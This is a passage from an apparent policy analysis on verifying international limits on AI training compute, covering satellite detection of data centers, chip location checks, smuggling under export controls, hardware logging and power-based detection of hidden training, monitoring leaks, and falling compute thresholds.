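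Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW and may fail below that. The cooling equipment makes this plausible, but the only direct evidence is one small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program for recognising data centers. It recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller sites, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. The four misses could also be partly chance, since a program that recognises half of all small sites would miss all four about one time in sixteen.

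Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers, which would matter a great deal in a search of a whole country. If a country had 500,000 large buildings and the program wrongly flagged one in a hundred, inspectors would have 5,000 false leads to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on a single analysis, which they say shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, not that smaller sites are undetectable. They add that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

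The practical limit could also be higher than 10 MW. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centers below 100 MW, since they get less news coverage. It also notes that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. It is easier for a program to recognise a data center in an image of the right place than for a researcher to find one without knowing where to look.

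Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data center's demand is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use less power at night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, so the records would only produce a list of places to check. In a 2023 survey that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Pilz and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide drew more than 10 MW, which they thought was probably an undercount. They estimated that between 10,000 and 30,000 drew more than 0.1 MW, and these would have to be found among millions of other customers.

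An unremarkable building with a large, constant demand for power would be worth inspecting. Suppose satellites alone would find 70 percent of sites of a certain size, and power records would find 50 percent. If the two methods failed independently, they would together miss only 15 percent of sites. In practice they would miss more than that, because small sites are hard to detect by either method.

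A state can take satellite pictures without anyone's permission, but it needs the other government's cooperation to obtain electricity records or fly an aircraft over a suspected site. Sensors that pick up vibration from cooling equipment could help confirm an underground data center, but only if inspectors already knew roughly where to put them.

These estimates are all for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They describe this range as very uncertain.

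### Site size and compute thresholds

The size of the smallest site that inspectors can find determines which thresholds they can enforce. For a site with 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Ten times as many chips would complete a run ten times as large in the same 29 days. The table shows how long a run would take if it were done entirely at one site, either at the 10 MW limit or a tenth of that size.

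| Size of run | 1,000 H100s (1 MW) | 10,000 H100s (10 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9 to 10 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 9 to 10 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years |

Satellites could not enforce MIRI's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, because a site far too small for them to recognise could finish such a run in a month. The draft treaty limits undeclared groups of chips to 16 H100s, which is meant to prevent this, since 16 would need about five years. But a secret site with many more than 16 could still escape the satellites, and only very complete chip records could show that none were missing.

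Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as the limit in a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Under a ban at that level, a 5 MW site could finish a prohibited run in two months, and nobody knows whether satellites would detect the site. The European Union uses the same number but avoids this problem because its rules apply to companies that want to sell their models openly in Europe.

Satellites become much more useful at 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the revoked US executive order. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s and 32 MW, three times the satellite limit. Such a site would probably be visible if its owner took no precautions, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a site of this size.

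Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP on training runs. A three-month run at that ceiling would need about 320,000 H100s and as much power as a large town. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a site of that size even if a state tried to hide it. Aguirre's licence requirement would be harder to enforce, because it covers any system capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which is about 1,000 H100s at peak speed. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues, has the same ceiling for training but would require licences from 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s. Inspectors could not recognise a site of either size from satellite images.

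A limit in megawatts also allows more computing as chips improve. By Epoch AI's figures, the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Huawei's site in Horinger has about 480. A 10 MW site would therefore have about 12,000 H100-equivalents with Abilene's mix of chips but fewer than 5,000 with Horinger's. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, the limit would also have to come down to keep covering that capability.

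### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Inspectors who have found a chip also need to know that it stays where it is. They could visit repeatedly or query the chip remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip. The chip returns a code that proves its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took.

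Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 100 kilometers × round-trip time in milliseconds.

Suppose a cloud company in southern Malaysia says it has 1,000 AI chips, and the server that times their answers is in Singapore. A chip that answers within three milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

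A slow answer proves little, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. The chip could be in China, or it could be nearby on a bad connection. A fast answer shows that the chip is close, but not which building it is in, or even which side of a nearby border it is on. Servers in several places could narrow the area.

That vagueness may help in negotiations. Scher and Thiergart point out that a government could prove roughly where its chips are without letting anyone into the building or revealing the building's exact location. The method's main technical weakness is the secret key that each chip uses to prove its identity. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Chips would need better protection against tampering before rival states could rely on them.

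Location checks also cannot find chips that were never registered. If a registered chip stops responding, it may have been stolen or just switched off, so the agreement would need a rule for such cases, such as a deadline after which inspectors may visit.

Transformer reports that engineers have demonstrated the technique on H100s and that related methods are already in commercial use. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Around the start of December 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chip locations for US government audits (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The requirement applies to "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

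American law does not yet require exported AI chips to verify their location. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required them to do so within 180 days of enactment (TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the text). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. According to Eastland, the measure would accept either location tracking or some way of monitoring inventory.

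A treaty could use the same physics but would probably need different software, because China would be unlikely to let an American company's program report on its data centers to Washington. The two sides would have to agree on who runs the servers and let each other's engineers examine the part of the chip that responds to them.

### Export controls as a test

American export controls provide the best evidence so far of how well a government can keep track of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and large numbers have reached China anyway. In a paper from CNAS (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In one case that CNAS describes, a smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s.

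Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 of these, so the lower end has fairly direct support. The median estimate of 660,000 includes an allowance for undetected smuggling, which is more speculative.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap could reflect smuggling, but does not prove it, because countries often classify the same goods differently. Inspectors could find similar discrepancies by comparing records that different people keep.

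American prosecutors have brought several chip-smuggling cases. In November 2025 they indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly shipping chips through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Senate has also passed a bill that would give informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines resulting from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

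Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 percent of the AI computing capacity sold worldwide, but roughly a third of China's total and enough to fill 66 sites with 10,000 H100s each. A tracking system that followed 97 percent of the world's chips could still fail badly if most of the missing ones ended up in one country.

Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting time in overseas data centers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and apparently do not tell the US government either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of all the AI capacity available to China, including rented chips. The first, based on adding up the sources of supply, is 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The second, based on what China's AI industry would need, is 2.8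 million, though its author admits to a good deal of guesswork.

Location verification does not help when companies rent chips remotely, because the chips never move. The US Commerce Department therefore issued a rule on 16 November 2026 about who uses them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centers are counted together toward that amount. The rule took effect three days later and formally repealed the AI Diffusion framework, which the department had never enforced.

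The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days, so the American rule applies at almost as small a scale as MIRI's treaty. Satellites could not enforce the rule, and the department relies on paperwork instead. Exporters must keep records of how a data center checks its customers' ownership, and must treat a data center's refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. Five countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, face additional licence requirements. Malaysia has separately said that its data centers will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

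These rules are too recent for anyone to know whether they work. They also exempt commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in online shops. Applying that exemption requires knowing what a customer's chips are doing as well as who the customer is.

### From export controls to an agreement

The smuggling record does not show that an agreement would fail, because export controls operate under different conditions. China never accepted them. Its companies have no duty to tell Washington what they own, American inspectors cannot search Chinese data centers, and the Chinese government has little reason to stop a trade that benefits its industry. The controls also forbid the purchase itself. Many buyers presumably want chips for ordinary commercial work and would have bought them openly if they could.

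An agreement that both countries joined could let those buyers keep their chips as long as they declared them. Importing the chips broke American law, so a Chinese owner might come forward if the United States promised not to pursue the suppliers. China would also have promised to declare its stock. Its police, customs officers and tax records, which don't help Washington now, could then be used to find chips that private owners hadn't declared. Inspectors who found an undeclared cluster would have evidence of a violation without having to prove how the chips got there.

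Finding chips that a government has hidden would probably also be harder than catching smugglers. If the Chinese or American government decided to cheat, it could use its own officials, land and money, which no smuggling ring could match. Police who might otherwise help find a private company's hidden chips would be protecting the government's instead. Export controls have mostly tested whether officials can stop traders seeking profit, so they provide little evidence about how hard it would be to catch a government trying to win an arms race.

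The smuggled chips would be a problem on the first day. The US government's estimate of China's chips might be a million H100-equivalents higher than China's declaration, and the Chinese government might not know which companies had the undeclared chips. If negotiators demanded a complete list immediately, the agreement could collapse over chips that nobody had deliberately hidden. Allowing time for corrections, with visits and repeated declarations, would be more realistic.

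The record of smuggling is most relevant to countries outside an agreement. If the United States and China joined but a country with many data centers stayed out, inspectors would have to stop chips from being smuggled there, much as American officials now try to keep them out of China. Today's controls suggest that inspectors could make smuggling slower and more expensive but could not prevent it.

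### Trials that would settle more of the question

Much of the disagreement about hidden data centers comes from a lack of measurements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its general method but not a detailed guide to reading the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. Neither shows how many sites a search would miss, because nobody has a complete list of data centers to compare the results with.

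A blind trial could test how reliably data centers can be found. A few friendly governments would compile a secret list of data centers between 1 and 100 MW on their territory, then ask a separate team to find them. The team would start with satellite images alone, then add electricity records, and finally add manufacturers' sales records. The organisers would measure how many sites of each size the team found, how many false leads it followed and how long it took. The trial would need a fair number of sites of each size. If the team found all 30 sites of a given size, for example, the organisers could be 95 percent confident that it would find at least 90 percent of similar sites.

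In a second trial, a host government would try to hide a few of the sites, since the estimates for deliberate concealment have the least evidence behind them. The government would probably keep the details secret, but it could publish the share of sites that the team found. A third trial could test the records instead of the search. Nvidia and its customers would try to account for every AI chip sold to one country by serial number, and inspectors would check a random sample in person.

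A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would look enforceable at present chip speeds if searchers could reliably find 30 MW sites that a government was trying to hide. If they often missed sites of that size, enforcing even this high limit would depend on how many chips the records could account for. Enforcing MIRI's much lower limit would depend on the records either way.

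## Whether inspectors can tell what the chips are doing

Even if inspectors found every chip in a country, they would have difficulty telling what the chips were doing. The same chips can train a model or run a finished one, and the difference, as with drones, lies in software. A data center that runs a model for customers one day could start training a forbidden one the next without any visible change to the building.

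Inspectors still have an easier job at a data center than at a drone base. A data center doesn't move, so they can install instruments and leave them there. A large training run usually lasts for weeks or months, which gives inspectors many chances to notice it. If they have the same starting point, data and settings, they can also rerun part of the training and check whether the result matches what the developer reported.

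### Repeating part of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built a protocol around this possibility. (Chinchilla was a language model of the time.) It works as follows:

1. At random moments, on average every ten days, software built into each chip pauses its work and copies the part of the model in its memory to the developer's storage. The chip keeps a hash of the copy.
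2. The developer keeps a record of the run. It contains the training data in the order the model received them, the settings, and full copies of the parameters at regular intervals, called checkpoints. Inspectors receive only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and examine them on site or at a neutral place. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
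4. For each stored hash, the developer has to name the training run that produced it.
5. The developer loads the record of that run into a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster confirms that the record matches the hashes.
6. The cluster starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares its result with the developer's. It does this for a few randomly chosen segments.
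7. A program in the cluster adds up the compute of the whole run and reports whether it broke the limit.

The copy from the chip's memory acts as a fingerprint. It contains millions or billions of numbers whose values depend on everything the model has learned so far. A developer would probably find it very hard to construct a different, innocent run that produces the same numbers. Inference should be easier to check, because the parameters stay fixed while a model answers questions. A copy taken during inference should match a model the developer has already declared.

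Hashing a recording of a drone attack can show that nobody altered it afterwards. With AI chips, inspectors can also find out whether the developer's record was accurate when the developer made it.

Suppose a developer has saved 10,000 checkpoints and has faked 5 percent of the segments between them. If the cluster repeats 60 segments chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one fake is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

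The cluster would do only 0.6 percent of the original computation. With more checkpoints, each segment takes less computation to repeat, but a single checkpoint may take up terabytes, and the developer has to keep them all until the inspection.

The results will never match exactly, because tiny numerical differences between chips make identical runs diverge, so inspectors have to accept small deviations. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar check for customers of commercial AI services. It requires hashes to match exactly but allows recomputed numbers to differ within a tolerance.

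Cheaters can exploit such tests. Shavit reports that researchers have already faked records that pass an earlier version of them. A government might also be willing to use more compute to forge records than to do the forbidden run. Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem.

He suggests ways to make forgery harder. Every run would have to start from random parameters generated by a public procedure, so that a developer could not present one long run as several short ones. The developer could also hand over a hash of the training data and settings before starting, which would prevent it from changing them later to fit a fingerprint. The second measure is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts at a task become training data and nobody has that data in advance. Frontier developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, which makes this gap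 more serious than it was in 2023.

### How many chips to inspect

A forbidden run uses many chips, and inspectors need to catch only one of them. Suppose a country has declared a million H100s under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer secretly uses 32,000 of them for six months and reaches 2 × 10²⁶. During the last three months the run is over the limit, so any copy of the model from that period is evidence of a violation. At one copy every ten days, nearly all of the 32,000 chips will hold such evidence. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.2 percent chance of exposing the run, and for *n* chips

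chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 0.032)ⁿ.

Inspectors would need to check 71 chips for a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation. Lower limits require many more inspections, because a smaller training run uses fewer chips. The table assumes that the developer again uses twice the compute the limit allows and takes six months.

| Limit | Chips in the forbidden run, out of a million | Chips to inspect for a 90 percent chance |
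|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 71 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | about 720 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | about 7,200 |

Shavit made a similar estimate for the whole world. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and wanted a 90 percent chance of catching any run on the scale of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. That would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. His ten million chips equal 30 million H100s, somewhat more than manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, so the estimate is still on the right scale.

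These numbers hold only if the logging works. Many chips already in use lack the security features that logging needs. Hardware experts generally expect that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so Shavit relies on inspectors to spot the damage that such an attack usually leaves. Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modeling, that the logging software cannot easily distinguish from AI training. Shavit would therefore have to exempt some chips, and his guarantee would cover only the chips that owners let inspectors monitor.

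### Six layers and a shared data center

Any one verification method may fail, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six methods, or "layers", that work largely independently. Inspectors would use them to check that developers had described their declared work accurately and that known data centers did no undeclared work.

| Layer | How it works | Advantage | Weakness |
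|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own work | Reveals the most about how the chips were used | Rivals may distrust the supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
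| Analog sensors | Instruments measure power use or other physical signals, and separate chips repeat some of the declared work | Can work with existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie without being caught |
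| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | A state may be able to do it alone | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Inspectors can combine the sensors and the repeated work in what researchers call compute accounting. Suppose a site could perform 100 units of computation in a month, and inspectors have confirmed 93 units of declared work. The developer must explain the remaining seven unless they are too few for a forbidden run.

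Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, based their study on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. They think states could start using the three personnel layers with relatively little preparation, but they expect cheats will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) combines two of these elements. Simple monitoring hardware in each data center would record evidence of what the chips did. A separate data center, which both sides had verified, would analyse that evidence without showing it to either. The scheme is based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can train a model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use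 AI for secret work, and a treaty has to cover that work too.

Harack and colleagues also rate how well states could verify different agreements, which allows a direct comparison with weapons.

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Neither kind of agreement can be verified well today. Harack and colleagues expect data centers to become easier to verify than autonomous weapons because states can install equipment in data centers, whereas weapons are mobile and governments are especially secretive about them. The ratings are expert judgments, and the favorable rating for data centers depends on major investment in equipment that states do not yet have.

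Scher and Thiergart were similarly cautious in November 2024, when they thought most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. The most promising exception was a secure processor attached to an AI chip, which could check the chip's memory against the declared work. They estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

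By 2026 some of this work had reached the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that taps the network of one rack of H200s and repeats some of the rack's work. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment that a government-funded team tries to defeat. The team is free to publish failures as well as successes, but Amodo reports no results from either project. Most measured results so far are on the simpler question of whether an instrument outside the chip can tell training from inference.

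### Differences in network traffic

During training, the chips working on a model have to combine their results after every step. In a simple arrangement, each group of chips sends an update for every parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters and two bytes per update, each group sends 200 gigabytes per step. A chatbot sends its answer in fragments of text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the usual packaging around each fragment takes about 200 bytes. An answer of 1,000 fragments therefore takes about 200 kilobytes, a millionth of the training update.

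Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent training instead of detecting it. Inspectors would require the chips in a data center to be divided into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and a slow connection to everything else. At one gigabit per second, a 200-gigabyte update would take about 27 minutes to cross that connection, and communication alone would take five years for a run with 100,000 steps. The same connection could carry about 600,000 fragments of text per second. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but not access to the developer's code.

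A single group could still train a smaller model. At 40 percent of peak speed, 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months for 10²⁴ FLOP, so slow connections would not enforce MIRI's limit. The same chips would need more than 60 years for 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and Thiergart think the method requires only minor changes to existing technology, but it fails if developers learn to send much smaller updates or send them less often.

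### Differences in power draw

Training and inference also use electricity differently. Unlike inference, training updates the parameters at every step. The update mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power use briefly drops.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, looked for this pattern with a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A program trained on some of the models sorted recordings of the others into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

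They also tried to disguise training in four ways. Tested on each disguise after being given examples of the others, the program caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. The hardest disguise to catch hid small updates to part of a model among a lot of ordinary inference, and the program caught it between 48 and 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, whether or not the program caught them.

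Inspectors would not need a probe if they could rely on the chip's own readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) detected training with about 98 percent accuracy from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use. Detection fell to 43 percent when they disguised the training in the way that was hardest to detect. A more basic weakness is that inspectors get the readings through the owner's software, so the owner could send old readings during a forbidden run.

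The newest test needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current supplied to one H200 during permitted work, then used a program to flag anything that looked different. The program caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid between periods of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

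That is impressive for one chip, but a single false alarm is not enough to estimate the rate reliably. If 10,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. Even a correct alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless.

The scheme's weak point is the recording of permitted work, because the chip's owner controls the chip while inspectors make the recording. Kimpson added 18 five-second pieces of training, a minute and a half in total, to the 340 pieces that set the alarm level. The program then no longer detected the best-hidden training run, and it gave no warning that anything was wrong. It still recognised ordinary training, so a simple test of the equipment would have missed the fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and test the program with well-disguised examples of training.

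Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, while frontier training uses many thousands of chips. Kimpson's experiment and Gargiulo and Kulp's both used hardware that Amodo hosts, so other laboratories still need to repeat the results. Neither experiment included reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers between updates, so the power draw may look more like that of inference.

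Metering a whole building would be far more practical than metering every chip. When a large cluster trains a model, thousands of chips calculate together and then wait while they exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, about once a second. Inference has no such rhythm when customers' requests arrive at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar that can follow the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

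In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but the method detected 87 percent of these runs after a full day. A small training experiment suggested that the developer would need 93 percent more compute to get the same result with this disguise.

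These detection rates come entirely from simulated data, and nobody has yet checked the method against an external meter at a real site with many chips. A developer could also put batteries between the chips and the meter to smooth out the rhythm. Some operators may install batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid. Inspectors would then have to put the meter between the batteries and the chips.

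Measuring how much computation took place is harder than recognising training. The energy per operation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to estimate how much hidden work a power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case it was 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format. They also designed an actual schedule that hid at least 41 percent.

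If inspectors could repeat the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions, the upper bound fell to 5.9 percent. This is a large improvement, but at a site with a million H100s, 5.9 percent would still be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 days. Power accounting may therefore work better for smaller sites, while the largest ones need additional checks on what the chips are running.

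### What outsiders can learn without access

Almost all of these methods require equipment inside the data center or records from its owner. A satellite image can suggest how much a site could compute, but not whether its chips were used to train a model or to answer questions. Public estimates also don't cover the newest closed models well. The largest training run that Epoch AI has been able to estimate is still Grok 4's. A government enforcing a compute limit on closed models would have to rely on the developers' word, its spies or an inspection.

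### Monitoring as spying

The need for access brings back the problem of secrecy. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because of problems with monitoring, even though an agreement would save both sides the cost of an arms race. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens that state's security. If no arrangement meets both conditions, the states keep arming.

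In Daley's reading of their theory, the conflict is worst where outside monitoring is insufficient and a facility contains both permitted and forbidden activities. Frontier data centers fit this description well. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit may also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work.

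Even a short compliance report can reveal sensitive information. Daley points out that a series of reports may show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Records of when chips were unavailable may show how reliable a country's computing is, which would interest an enemy planning a cyberattack. An intelligence agency could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications. It could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI, so a state has to consider what its rivals might eventually learn from the reports it hands over.

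A power probe that can detect hidden training might also help a rival steal the model. Gargiulo and Kulp note that most published research on physical signals from chips describes attacks, and other researchers have used these signals to recover the structure and parameters of AI models.

Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer inspectors need from all other information, since a promise by inspectors to ignore the rest would not be enough. The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Before an agreement, technical experts would measure how much a system reveals when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data.

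Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that a whole system could do the same against a hostile state. Filterability also cannot control what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

### How engineers would limit the leaks

Engineers have designed parts of what Daley is asking for. Shavit's trusted cluster gives inspectors a yes-or-no answer without revealing the model or the data. A developer can remove the storage from its chips before sending them to a neutral site for inspection.

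Cankaya and colleagues apply the same principle to the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. Their device would compute a hash of every message that enters or leaves and send only the hashes to the inspectors. A passive splitter would give the developer an identical copy of that signal, so the developer could confirm that the device was sending nothing else. Each side would need to trust only its own processors, which matters because no single known technique can reliably rule out hidden changes to a chip by a powerful state.

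Inspectors could later pick any message and ask the developer to prove, in a secure facility, that it came from declared work. If one message in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, however many messages there were. A developer could still train a forbidden model inside the building, but the device is meant to stop the developer from secretly sending the model out. The device is only a design so far, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

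The parties could also choose instruments that record no more than necessary. Gargiulo and Kulp lost little accuracy when they cut their readings from ten million a second to about 39,000, and the simulated building meter needs only two a second. Someone would still have to measure how much these slower readings reveal.

These designs address much of Daley's concern about individual inspections. His concern about patterns over time is harder to address, since even a yes-or-no answer has a date and comes from a particular site. This may matter less than he suggests for the agreement in his example, because the two governments would already have to declare every large training run, so each would know how often the other's developers started one.

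Military and intelligence work would remain the hardest to verify. A government could keep it in separate data centers and exclude those from inspection, but a forbidden run could take place there. If the government admitted inspectors, it would have to put secret records into the trusted cluster and rely heavily on it. Scher and Thiergart call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order", and Shavit expects it could be quite challenging to maintain.

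Some methods also need more access as they become more reliable. Kimpson's monitor works only if inspectors supervise the recording of permitted work, and the power accounting became useful only when inspectors could repeat that work. Designers can limit what leaves the building, but they cannot yet offer a strong check without letting inspectors inside.

### A test with two teams of attackers

Governments could answer much of this question with a trial at a data center with several thousand chips. The host would run ordinary inference while a team tried to hide training runs of different sizes. Inspectors would look for those runs with power meters, network taps and recomputation, using each method alone and then all three together. Some of the hidden runs should use reinforcement learning, and some should be disguised by people who know exactly how the detectors work.

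A second team would receive only the data that inspectors get and try to discover what the host wanted to keep secret, such as the size of its models, its training schedule and its equipment failures. Daley wants these tests to disclose their funding, publish their margins of error and be repeated independently, and he wants a panel that both sides trust to handle the sensitive details. He would run the tests in short cycles, before governments commit to positions in treaty talks.

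The trial would also have to last long enough to measure false alarms. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the equipment raises no more than one false alarm a week at a site with 10,000 chips would require running it there for three weeks without a false alarm. That is about five million chip-hours, compared with the 8.8 hours of permitted work in Kimpson's test.

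## Whether a compute limit keeps tracking capability

Even if inspectors could find every chip and check every training run, a compute limit could gradually stop limiting capability. Developers keep finding better ways to design models, choose training text and adjust parameters, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Researchers usually count better training data as part of it, because most measurements cannot separate the effects of data from those of algorithms.

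Suppose a model with a certain capability takes C₀ FLOP to train today, and efficiency grows by a factor of g every year. After t years, an equally capable model takes

C₀ ÷ gᵗ FLOP.

This falls to a threshold T after

t = ln(C₀ ÷ T) ÷ ln(g) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50 times a threshold of 10²⁵. If efficiency triples every year, a developer could train a model as capable as Grok 4 without crossing that threshold after ln(50) ÷ ln(3), or about 3.6 years. The answer depends heavily on g, and recent estimates of it range from about 2 to 60.

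### How researchers estimate the rate

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early estimate of how fast the compute needed for image recognition falls. By 2019, a developer needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

For language models, the most widely cited figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted standard English texts. They then fitted an equation in which a model's error falls as it gets more parameters and training text, and each parameter and piece of text counts for more each year. The compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most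 people round to three. The 95 percent confidence interval for this factor is 1.8 to 6.3.

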